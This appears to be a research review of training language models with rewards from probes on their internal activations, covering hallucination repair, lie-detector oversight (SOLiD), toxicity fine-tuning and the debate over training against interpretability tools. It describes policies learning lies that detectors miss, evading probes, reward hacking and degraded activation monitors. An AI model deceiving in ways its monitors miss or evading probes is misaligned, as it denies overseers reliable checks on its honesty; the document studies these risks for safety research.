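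The Cambridge scorer was an unrelated model with different training. Here, the scorer and the policy start out identical, so the reward initially depends on information the policy itself has. The two can diverge as training continues. A KL penalty limits this only loosely, because its weight β is just 0.02 and the researchers replaced its reference model with the current policy after 192 steps, while the scorer stayed frozen.

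The design requires keeping a second 12-billion-parameter model in memory during training. This copy also provides the ratings for legibility and substance.

The frozen copy is no longer needed after training. Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 repairs, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained policy's own. The repairs chosen with the frozen copy's activations corrected 22.7% of the false claims caught and retracted 32.7%, compared with 22.9% and 32.4% for those chosen with the policy's own. Training had not noticeably changed the activations in ways that affected these probes, although the researchers say that the policy might learn to evade them with more training.

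### Where the 58% comes from

The researchers tested the system on 999 new prompts, using the same Gemini procedure to find false claims. The best version inserts repairs as the policy writes. It samples 32 repairs for each flagged claim, picks the most common action, and uses the repair with the highest probe score for that action. Averages over the paper's three sets of test runs show how the reduction adds up:

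| Stage | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 17.5 |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 |
| Trained policy with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| After subtracting the 3.1 false claims it successfully repaired | 6.5 |
| After adding the 0.9 true claims it wrongly changed | 7.4 |

The drop from 17.5 to 7.4 is 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 come from the change in the policy itself, 35 from inserting repairs into the text, and a net 13 from repairing individual claims.

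Without probes, the trained model keeps only the 10 points that come from the policy itself. This gain is a side effect, because training rewarded repairs rather than original answers. It suggests that practice at correcting mistakes makes a model slightly less likely to make them, but the gain is modest for someone who wants a more truthful model without extra machinery.

Getting the 35 points from inserting repairs requires the localisation and classification probes at run time. A repair leaves the false claim in place and adds a phrase such as "actually, let me check that", followed by the retraction or correction, and the policy continues from there. Later text is then less likely to build on the mistake, and the policy may also become more careful in general.

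Much of this effect doesn't require a trained policy. Goodfire reports that when untrained Gemma inserted its own repairs where the probes flagged, the effect on later text alone reduced hallucinations by 24.9%, even though most of the repairs failed. Including the successful repairs, the total reduction was about 31%. Training raised this to about 57% with one attempt per repair, and choosing the best of 32 attempts added about one more percentage point.

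The 13 points from repairing claims also depend on the probes that find those claims. The reward probes are needed at run time only to choose among several attempts.

Some users may prefer an uninterrupted answer with the repairs listed separately. The policy then cannot react to its repairs as it writes, so the 35 points are lost. But the answer also contains more false claims to repair, so the repairs contribute more to the total reduction. With one attempt per claim, the total reduction was 31%, of which 10 points came from the policy and 21 from the repairs.

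### Missed claims and bad repairs

At the 0.7 cutoff, when the policy inserted its repairs, 85% of the claims that the probes flagged were false (precision), and the probes flagged 56% of all false claims (recall). Without inserted repairs, precision was 88% and recall was 61%.

Recall is low despite the AUROC of 0.94 because the AUROC measures ranking over all possible cutoffs, while the system uses a high cutoff that misses many false claims in order to avoid false alarms. The AUROC test was also easier because it used claim boundaries marked by Gemini and text from the original model, whereas the running system has to find the boundaries itself in text from the trained policy. A lower cutoff would catch more false claims but also flag more true ones, nearly all of which the policy would alter.

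The probes miss 4.2 of the 9.6 false claims in an average answer with inserted repairs. Of the 5.4 they detect, the policy corrects 1.2, retracts 1.9 and fails to repair 2.3.

An accurate correction may still be less useful to the reader than the original claim would have been if true. One answer cited a study by "Weinberg et al. (2010)" on cancer metabolism. The policy wrote that there was no such specific study and referred instead to "numerous studies" on the subject. Gemini graded this as fixed because the new statement was accurate, although it gave the reader no source to look up.

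Some retractions go too far. After naming the wrong people in *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known US Supreme Court tax case, the policy said the case did not seem to exist. In about 3% of answers with inserted repairs, a mistake like this disrupted the rest of the text. For example, the policy wrongly said it was not familiar with *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the case it had been describing. It then kept making claims about the case and immediately retracting them. Prasad and colleagues expect a better base model and training with inserted repairs to solve this problem.

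### Other uses of the same labels

A simpler approach would be to ask Gemma to rate its own repairs from 1 to 10. Prasad and colleagues compared these ratings with the probes by using each to choose among repairs from the untrained model. With one attempt per claim, 17% of the repairs succeeded. Choosing from 256 attempts raised the success rate to 34% with the probes but only 22% with Gemma's ratings. The researchers report a gap of nearly 15 percentage points, although the averages in their full results give about 13.

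Gemma's ratings also worked badly as a reward in an earlier version of the project, where a policy trained on them hallucinated more than before. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with the final method because of the cost.

As in Liu and colleagues' work on GPT-J, this comparison gives the probes an advantage, because they learned from about 630,000 graded repairs while Gemma had only a prompt. It shows that Gemma's activations contain useful information that its ratings omit, but not that a probe is the best use of the labels.

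A fairer alternative is to fine-tune Gemma directly on the graded repairs, the kind of check the Cambridge thesis lacked. Prasad and colleagues did this for two passes through the data. The number of training steps implies about 176,000 examples, which closely matches the number of successful repairs, so they probably left out the failures. The following table gives the total reduction in hallucinations with one attempt per repair. The figures for the untrained model and the 57% come from applying the paper's formula to its published results.

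| Model, used with the probes | Repairs inserted | Repairs listed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 31% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned on graded repairs | 39% | 10% |
| Trained with probe rewards | 57% | 31% |

Fine-tuning also failed to reduce false claims in the model's original answers. These results are better evidence for probe rewards than the Cambridge experiment, where training directly on labels seemed to work at least as well.

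This difference fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why reward models help, because writing a good correction is much harder than judging one, while writing a one-word QNLI answer is not much harder than judging it. The probes also let the system apply what they had learned from Gemini to nearly 12 million new repairs. However, the researchers tested the fine-tuned model on only one set of runs and used far less computation to train it, so better fine-tuning might close part of the gap.

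### Effects on the rest of the model's behaviour

Ordinary answers contained about as many claims after training as before (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6), so the policy did not reduce its false claims there by making fewer claims. With inserted repairs, the average fell to 59.1. The share of claims that were false still fell from about 28% to 16%, so shorter or vaguer answers explain only a small part of the improvement.

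In a blind comparison of ordinary answers, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that training did not harm the answers' style or completeness. It also suggests that a 10% reduction in false claims was too small to affect Gemini's choices much, even though accuracy was one of its criteria.

Scores on eight of ten standard benchmarks changed by less than 1 percentage point. GPQA, a small set of difficult science questions, rose from 26.3% to 27.3%. MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

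The 2-point fall on MMLU deserves more attention than it gets. It amounts to about 280 of the benchmark's roughly 14,000 questions, which is more than chance would normally explain, and MMLU is one of the benchmarks that depend most on factual knowledge. Yet Goodfire reports on its web page that there was no degradation on standard benchmarks. The model may have lost some knowledge, or training may have changed how it phrases its answers, so that the scoring program recognises fewer of them.

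The scoring program had trouble with some answers. It gave untrained Gemma 23.3% on MATH, while Google reports 83.8%. Prasad and colleagues attribute such differences to prompts and scoring methods. Because the scores are so far below the model's real ability, the test might miss a moderate loss of mathematical skill.

### What the probes save

Without probes, the system could ask Gemini to grade every repair during training. At $35 per 1,000 web searches, the searches for 300 training steps would cost

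32,768 repairs per step × 300 steps × $0.035 = $344,064

The probe system took 12.43 hours to calculate rewards for the same number of steps, on 128 graphics processors that cost $2.40 an hour each:

12.43 hours × 128 processors × $2.40 ≈ $3,818

The ratio is about 90 to 1. Goodfire's web page gives an even lower cost, roughly $2,500 for a run of 360 steps, but doesn't show the calculation.

The estimate for Gemini is low in that it leaves out the cost of running the model itself, but training might have needed fewer steps with more accurate rewards from Gemini.

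The comparison also leaves out the cost of training the probes, which required labels from Gemini. Checking 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, takes about 1 million requests, and grading the repairs takes another 690,000. At the same price per request, the searches alone would cost about $59,000. Including this cost reduces the advantage on the first run from 90:1 to between 5:1 and 6:1.

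However, the labels are a one-time expense. Someone who trains several policies from the same starting model, or tries different settings, can reuse the probes and pay only the lower cost each time. A new starting model would probably need new probes because its activations would be different.

### The limits of the grader

The probes apply Gemini's judgement with less compute, but they cannot be expected to improve on it. Training rewards them for predicting what Gemini would decide after a web search, so, like any supervised probe, they are also rewarded for reproducing their labeller's consistent mistakes.

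Suppose Gemini tends to reject true claims about local history because few web pages mention them. Checking each claim twice will not help if both searches fail in the same way. The classification probe then learns to flag obscure local facts, and the policy learns to retract them. The final evaluation uses the same Gemini procedure, so it counts these retractions as successes.

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are consistent partly because the same procedure produces the training data and the evaluation. In response, they point to their manual audit of more than 500 randomly chosen examples. They repeated the web searches themselves and checked whether Gemini had marked each claim properly and given it a reasonable label. They also looked for weaknesses, such as ambiguous claims and claims that depend on distant parts of the text.

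The audit makes a gross failure of the grader unlikely. But the paper does not report how often the human checkers disagreed with Gemini, so readers cannot tell how much of the 58% might come from shared errors. People who repeat a web search will also miss anything the search does not find. Goodfire has published a selection of answers from before and after training, with the flagged claims and repairs marked, so outsiders can check some of the grading.

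The standard benchmarks are the only tests in the paper with independent answer keys, and they show no clear gain in factual accuracy. They consist mostly of short questions, so they could miss an improvement in long answers. A set of long answers graded by subject experts would be a better test.

The most interesting claims for eliciting latent knowledge are the ones that Gemini left undecided, about 8 per answer. If Gemma's activations contained reliable information about whether these claims are true, a probe could judge them when the grader could not. But the evaluation does not count undecided claims as hallucinations, even when they are false, so its results cannot show whether the probes are right about them.

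## Whether training on a probe's verdict makes a model honest

A policy can earn higher probe scores by giving more honest answers or by telling more lies that the probe rates as honest. Suppose that before training, 80 out of 100 answers are honest and score 0.9, 18 are lies that score 0.2, and 2 are lies that the probe misses and scores at 0.9. The average score is 0.77. Training could raise it to 0.9 either by making every answer honest or by replacing the 18 lies that the probe catches with lies that it misses. In the second case, the policy lies as often as before.

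Someone who sees only the scores can't tell these outcomes apart. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target. Preference labels have the same weakness, but it causes an additional problem with probes because developers also hope to use probes to check whether a finished model is honest.

### What the policy gradient reinforces

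Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights, written θ, to increase the average reward:

J = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · r(x, y)

If the reward depends only on the text of the prompt and response, only the probabilities change with θ. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, the gradient is

∇J = Σ_y r(x, y) · ∇π_θ(y|x) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ]

A policy gradient algorithm samples a response, multiplies ∇log π_θ(y|x) by the reward, and moves the weights in that direction, which makes high-reward responses more probable. The probe contributes a single number, and no gradient passes through it.

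If the probe reads the policy's own activations, the score also depends on θ, and the full gradient has a second term, E[∇r_θ(x, y)]. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write out both terms in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. The first term changes which responses the policy gives. The second changes the activations behind a given response, so the score can rise while the text stays the same. Developers can remove the second term by treating the score as a constant when they calculate the gradient.

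Removing it doesn't stop training from reinforcing lies that the probe misses. Take a policy with three possible responses and one adjustable number for each, from which it calculates their probabilities. The gradient for each number is the response's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.67 here:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Gradient |
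|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.162 |
| Lie that the probe catches | 0.29 | 0.10 | −0.165 |
| Lie that the probe misses | 0.01 | 0.95 | +0.003 |

At first, training mostly replaces the lies that the probe catches with true answers, as developers want. Lies that the probe misses become only slightly more likely because the policy rarely produces them, and training wouldn't reinforce them at all if the policy never did. But they earn the highest reward, so training keeps making them more likely relative to true answers even after the caught lies have disappeared.

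How much training favors a lie that the probe misses depends on how much higher the lie's reward is than the truth's. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, a difference of 0.05 multiplies the optimal policy's odds of telling the lie rather than the truth by e^0.5, or about 1.6, which raises them from 1 in 70 to about 1 in 42. If evaluators also prefer the lie, so that its reward is higher by 1, the odds are multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000.

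### What a frozen scorer adds

When the probe is applied to a frozen copy of the starting model, a given text always gets the same score. This removes the second term of the gradient and prevents the kind of activation drift that made Bottman and Oblomkov's unchanged probe misclassify most bluffs. Dropping the second term while still applying the probe to the policy does not prevent this drift, because the policy's activations still change as its weights do.

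Fel and colleagues at Goodfire tested a frozen scorer for training a model against harmful responses. At the same level of usefulness, the resulting policy was less harmful than policies trained with continually updated probes, and probes could detect harmfulness in it more reliably. In separate experiments on reward hacking, where a model passes a test without doing the task properly, letting the gradient pass through the probe suppressed the hacking but badly damaged the original probe. Newly fitted linear probes could still detect the hacking.

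A frozen scorer can still misjudge text, and the policy gradient will reinforce whatever text the scorer overrates. The scorer also can't detect why the policy produced an answer. Fel and colleagues illustrate this with a model that screens job applications. An outside judge can see that a CV mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the model's score depends on it. Likewise, a frozen copy can represent an answer as false, but it has no access to the computation that led the policy to give that answer.

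For cases like this, Fel and colleagues propose penalising how much a model's output depends on an internal direction:

loss = task loss + λ · E[ν²]

Here ν measures how much the output responds to changes along the direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the sycophancy that the models otherwise learned from preference data, and new linear probes could still detect sycophancy afterwards. The method has to read the model being trained, so it lacks the protection of a frozen scorer.

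### A lie detector that chooses what to check

The most direct experiments on honesty use a probe to decide which answers people should check. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, call this approach SOLiD, for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Trusted but expensive labellers mark a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive.
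2. Researchers fit a linear probe to these labels, using activations from the middle layer of the original model.
3. The probe reads the remaining responses. A trusted labeller judges the ones it flags, and a cheaper labeller judges the others.
4. The resulting preference labels train the policy.

SOLiD does not use the probe after the third step. The probe reads the original model, and no gradient passes through it, so SOLiD has both safeguards described above.

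To test it, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 pairs of responses, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. Three commercial language models wrote the examples. In one example, the prompt describes an app that recommended unsuitable content to children because of a fault, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the fault, and the deceptive one denies any incident. Cundy and Gleave count a response as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the prompt.

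They simulated both kinds of labeller with fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. Cheap labellers therefore prefer lies, while trusted labellers prefer the truth. The chance that the labels favour the lie in a pair is

P(lie preferred) = σ(R_lie − R_truth)

This gives σ(1), or 73%, for an undetected lie and σ(−2), or 12%, for a detected one. Cundy and Gleave report the second figure as 5%, but their formula and rewards give 12%, the figure a later FAR.AI study uses.

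### When lying pays

Let t be the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. If a policy tells lies like those in the dataset without regard to which ones the detector misses, its average reward is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth earns 1. Indiscriminate lying earns less than that whenever the detector's true positive rate, t, is above 1/3, and it earns −0.7 when t is 0.9. A fairly poor detector therefore seems enough to make honesty the better policy.

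But a true positive rate is an average over the lies in a dataset, and the policy may tell a different mixture of lies. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the lies in the dataset, and the 10% it misses are all of one kind. A policy that tells only lies of that kind earns 2 every time, twice the reward for the truth. The threshold of 1/3 therefore applies to each kind of lie separately, and any kind the policy can produce earns more than the truth if the detector catches it less than a third of the time.

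As Cundy and Gleave acknowledge, SOLiD does not remove the incentive to lie. A policy acts on this incentive if training finds undetected lies and reinforces them enough. A better detector makes these lies harder to find because it leaves fewer examples for the reward model to learn from. In 60,000 pairs, a detector with a true positive rate of 70% leaves 18,000 undetected lies, while one with 99% leaves 600.

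### Honest and deceptive policies

Cundy and Gleave trained most of their policies from Llama 3.1 8B, using GRPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO needs no reward model. It uses the same preference loss as RLHF, but replaces the reward for each response with

β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

DPO learns only from existing pairs of responses, making the preferred response in each pair more probable, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. GRPO learns from new responses that the policy writes during training.

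The differences between the resulting policies were large. On the same 100 prompts, three of them lied this often:

| Training algorithm | Detector's true positive rate | Share of responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the deception rate rose to over 85% once the true positive rate fell below about 75%. This deception rate is far above 1/3, so these policies were not lying indiscriminately. With DPO, the deception rate rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates.

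Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO picks up how often the labels favour lies but can't easily learn which lies escape detection. They compare DPO's deception rate with a straight line from 73% for a detector that catches nothing to 5% for a perfect one. The figure for a perfect detector should be 12%, which means that at a true positive rate of 82% the labels favoured lying 23% of the time. The DPO policy lied 15% of the time, so it was more honest than its labels.

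The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. At a true positive rate of about 68%, GRPO policies lied undetected about 90% of the time when the penalty's coefficient, β, was below 0.05, though their answers became more formulaic as β fell. Deception fell towards zero as β rose. At a true positive rate of about 91%, β made much less difference. The penalty preserves honesty only if the reference model is honest, and Cundy and Gleave note that Llama's developers had already trained it to be honest.

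When the researchers replaced the usual reward model with one trained on the true values of 2, 1 and −1, policies generally became more deceptive at a given true positive rate. The new reward model represented the labels more accurately, including the higher value placed on undetected lies.

These results show that blocking gradients through the probe and having it read a frozen model are not enough to make a policy honest. The experiment is a demanding test, though, because the cheap labellers prefer lies. If undetected lies had earned the same reward as the truth, the reward would not have favoured lying.

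Some of the deceptive policies were still detectable. The scores of the policy that lied 93% of the time were mostly below the cutoff used in labelling, but many of its lies scored much higher than truthful answers. A lower cutoff would have caught those lies but also caused more false alarms.

### Larger models

SOLiD could work better on larger models because their activations may separate truth from lies more clearly, or worse because their reward models may learn more accurately which lies go undetected. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), using Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They trained the policies with a variant of GRPO and adjusted β during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model.

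Undetected deception is the share of all responses that were lies the detector missed at one fixed cutoff. With a true positive rate of 99% in labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The downward trend was robust for Llama at true positive rates of 80% and above. For Qwen it was noisier, and not statistically significant at 70% or below.

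The detectors were already very accurate on small models, with an AUROC above 0.98 throughout, so they had little room to improve. At true positive rates of 80% or less, larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies. The reference model, made by fine-tuning the original on the preferred responses, seems to have offset this. Larger reference models gave fewer undetected lies to begin with, and the limit on the KL divergence kept the policies close to them.

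Hollinsworth and colleagues used a regression to try to separate the effect of the reward model's preference for lies from the effect of the reference model's deception. The two effects did not differ significantly in 12 of 14 sets of experiments. The favourable trend therefore depends partly on larger models starting out more honest. It might not hold for a large model that had learned to deceive before this training began, or for training that moves the policy much further from its reference model.

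The labels also teach some lying even when the detector is nearly perfect. At a true positive rate of 99%, the labels favour the lie in

0.99 · 0.12 + 0.01 · 0.73 ≈ 0.126

or about one pair in eight. This comes mainly from the 12% chance that a simulated trusted labeller prefers a lie, so better trusted labels might reduce deception further.

### False alarms on unfamiliar data

The encouraging results depend on training the detector on the same kind of data as the policy. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried detectors trained on MASK, a set of situations that pressure a model to lie, and on TrueFalseFacts, 612 simple factual statements. These detectors led to about as little undetected deception as the DolusChat detector but wrongly flagged many more truthful responses.

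Hollinsworth and colleagues report these false positive rates on DolusChat at a true positive rate of 90%:

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

If 50 of 1,000 responses are lies, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% flags 45 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, it also flags about 3 truthful responses, so the trusted labeller has to check about 48 responses. At a false positive rate of 43%, it flags about 409 truthful responses, and the labeller has to check about 454.

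A detector can fail in the same way when it is used on text from a different source than its training text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector trained on text from commercial models wrongly flagged more than half of the Llama model's own truthful responses at high true positive rates. The researchers recommend training the detector on the model's own responses if the policy will also be trained on them.

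A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, has no trusted labeller after the detector's training. It gives every flagged response a reward of −1, whether or not it is true. With a false positive rate of f, the truth then earns

(1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f

With a MASK detector, f reached about 50% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at a true positive rate of 99%. By this formula, truthful responses would earn 0 on average, which is still more than the −0.97 for indiscriminate lying. This may explain why the researchers found no increase in deception, but the rewards would still discourage the kinds of truthful answer that the detector tends to flag. With a DolusChat detector, which rarely raised false alarms, SOLiD-Defer did about as well as the standard version.

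DolusChat also differs from the problem ELK is meant to solve. Anyone can spot its lies by comparing the response with the prompt, and Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor reading the text would do better than a probe. They have not tested SOLiD on lies about facts only the model knows, where labels for the detector would be hardest to get.

They also did not add the probe's score directly to the reward. They cite a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues that did add the score, using deception probes. Some policies in that study learned to evade the probes, but a strong enough KL penalty or a heavy enough weight on the probe's score prevented evasion.

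### The dispute over training on internals

Some researchers think that developers should not train on a model's internals at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unwanted thoughts partly favours thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training with interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He wants developers to train only on a model's final output, and to use anything that reveals how the model produced that output only for checking.

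A detector kept out of training is a better check on whether the trained model still lies than one used in training. Suppose the model lies in 10 of 200 test answers, and a detector kept out of training has an independent 50% chance of catching each lie. It will miss all ten only 0.1% of the time, so even a mediocre detector is useful. A detector used in training may miss all ten because training removed the lies it could catch and left the rest.

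Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimises for an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers accept this for outputs, and he sees no reason in principle to treat internals differently. Some criteria may also be easier to specify through internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

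Nanda expects training to take the easiest route to a higher reward. The probe has to be very robust if a policy can do well only by defeating it, but a less robust probe may be enough if honest behaviour is nearly as rewarding. SOLiD is a hard case by this standard because its rewards are higher for an undetected lie than for the truth. In Goodfire's work on hallucinations, a bad repair could earn a higher reward than a good one only if the probes or the other checks were wrong.

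He is more worried about repeatedly refitting a probe during training. That would probably make the training more effective, but it could eventually leave the model with activations that no probe can read. He thinks researchers could probably fit a new probe after training against a fixed one. He also doubts that interpretability is a dependable test yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

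Several commenters on Nanda's post disagreed. One argued that developers who train on outputs can still check a model's written reasoning and then its activations, but those who train on activations have nothing left to check. The same commenter expected AI companies to use any method that works unless someone has shown that it damages monitoring, and thought they should first have to show that it doesn't. Nanda answered that internals allow many different tests, some of which may still work when others fail, and he considers it a priority to find out which do.

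Nanda thought that fitting probes into leading companies' training systems would be so troublesome that it was unlikely to happen soon, but a commenter estimated that it would take a few days' work. Nanda later accepted that it seemed feasible, noting that a conventional reward model is much like a linear probe on a network's last layer, and that using reward models apparently had not harmed interpretability much. The comparison is fair, but a reward model normally reads its own activations, not the policy's, so its long use in RLHF is evidence about separate scorers rather than probes on the model being trained.

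#### Beliefs and desires

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, but argues that the human brain does something similar to interpretability-in-the-loop training without the most obvious problem. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must respond to information inside the brain's learned model of the world.

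According to Byrnes, this works because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. The reward changes what a person wants, but it doesn't directly change the beliefs that the reward system reads. Language models don't have this separation, so training a model to behave differently can also change how it represents the world.

A frozen scorer provides a little of this separation, because the reward can't change the activations that the probe reads. But training can still change the policy's own representations. In the comments, one researcher suggested updating only the weights responsible for desires, but acknowledged that nobody knows whether such weights exist or how to create them.

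Byrnes soon qualified his argument in a footnote. Even if a system has separate beliefs and desires, when it happens to deceive in a way the detector misses, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. The policy gradient has the same effect on the missed lie in the three-response example. He still considers the brain-like design worth studying, though it might fail for other reasons.

#### Goodfire's reply

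Goodfire proposes avoiding "fighting gradient descent", as it did in its hallucination work by using a frozen scorer. Prasad and colleagues argue that behaviour was far easier to change in that work than representations, since their reward probes still worked on the trained policy's activations. They call this "only a first data point".

The result is encouraging for monitoring, but it comes from the same probes that supplied the reward. If the policy had learned to write repairs that these probes overrate, the probes could overrate them on either set of activations. A stronger test would use detectors that had no part in training.

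### A test with held-out probes

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (October 2025), Wehner and Fritz ran such a test by training Gemma-3-1B to respond less offensively to toxic online comments. The test concerned toxicity rather than honesty, but because anyone can recognise toxic text without a probe, it is easy to check whether the model's behaviour really changed.

The model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. A linear probe scored the responses for toxicity, and for each comment the lowest-scoring response became the preferred one for DPO and the highest-scoring the rejected one. In other runs, the scores came from the average of ten probes or from a separate classifier that reads only text. After training, the researchers tested the probes used in training, held-out probes fitted before training to different examples, and new probes fitted to the trained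 model.

| Source of the scores | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of responses were toxic. Training on the probes' scores reduced toxicity and left it easy to detect, even for probes not used in training. Surprisingly, probes worked worst after training on the text classifier's scores. If that result holds up, training only on outputs, as Mowshowitz recommends, doesn't guarantee that a model's internals stay readable.

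Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on the probes' scores encourages the model to keep the features that the probes detect, because the model has to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. The evidence is weak. They ran each condition only once and describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four responses. The held-out probes also used the same method and source of labels as the training probes, so all of them could miss the same things.

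The researchers also fine-tuned the model on toxic comments with a probe's toxicity score added to the loss, so that the gradient passed through the probe. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38%, and adding the probe lowered this only to 35%. The probes used in training had a slightly lower AUROC (0.942 to 0.958) than after ordinary fine-tuning (0.974), while new probes did about as well as before. This fits the expectation that passing the gradient through a probe puts that probe most at risk.

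Fel and colleagues found mostly the same in larger experiments. The original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score, and newly fitted linear probes could detect the unwanted behaviour in most cases. Fel and colleagues also warn that one failed probe doesn't show that a layer has lost the information, since a new or more flexible probe may still find it.

But refitting may not always help. When Hollinsworth and colleagues refitted their lie detector on the trained policy's activations, the rate of undetected deception hardly changed. Refitting also requires new labelled examples. Another classifier can supply these for toxicity, but if a model may be lying about facts that nobody can check, nobody can label which of its new answers are lies.

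### How reliable the monitors are now

The case for keeping a model's internals out of training depends partly on how good a test they provide. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

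Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will have to rely more on activations to check their models, so damaging monitors that read activations during training would do more harm than it does today.
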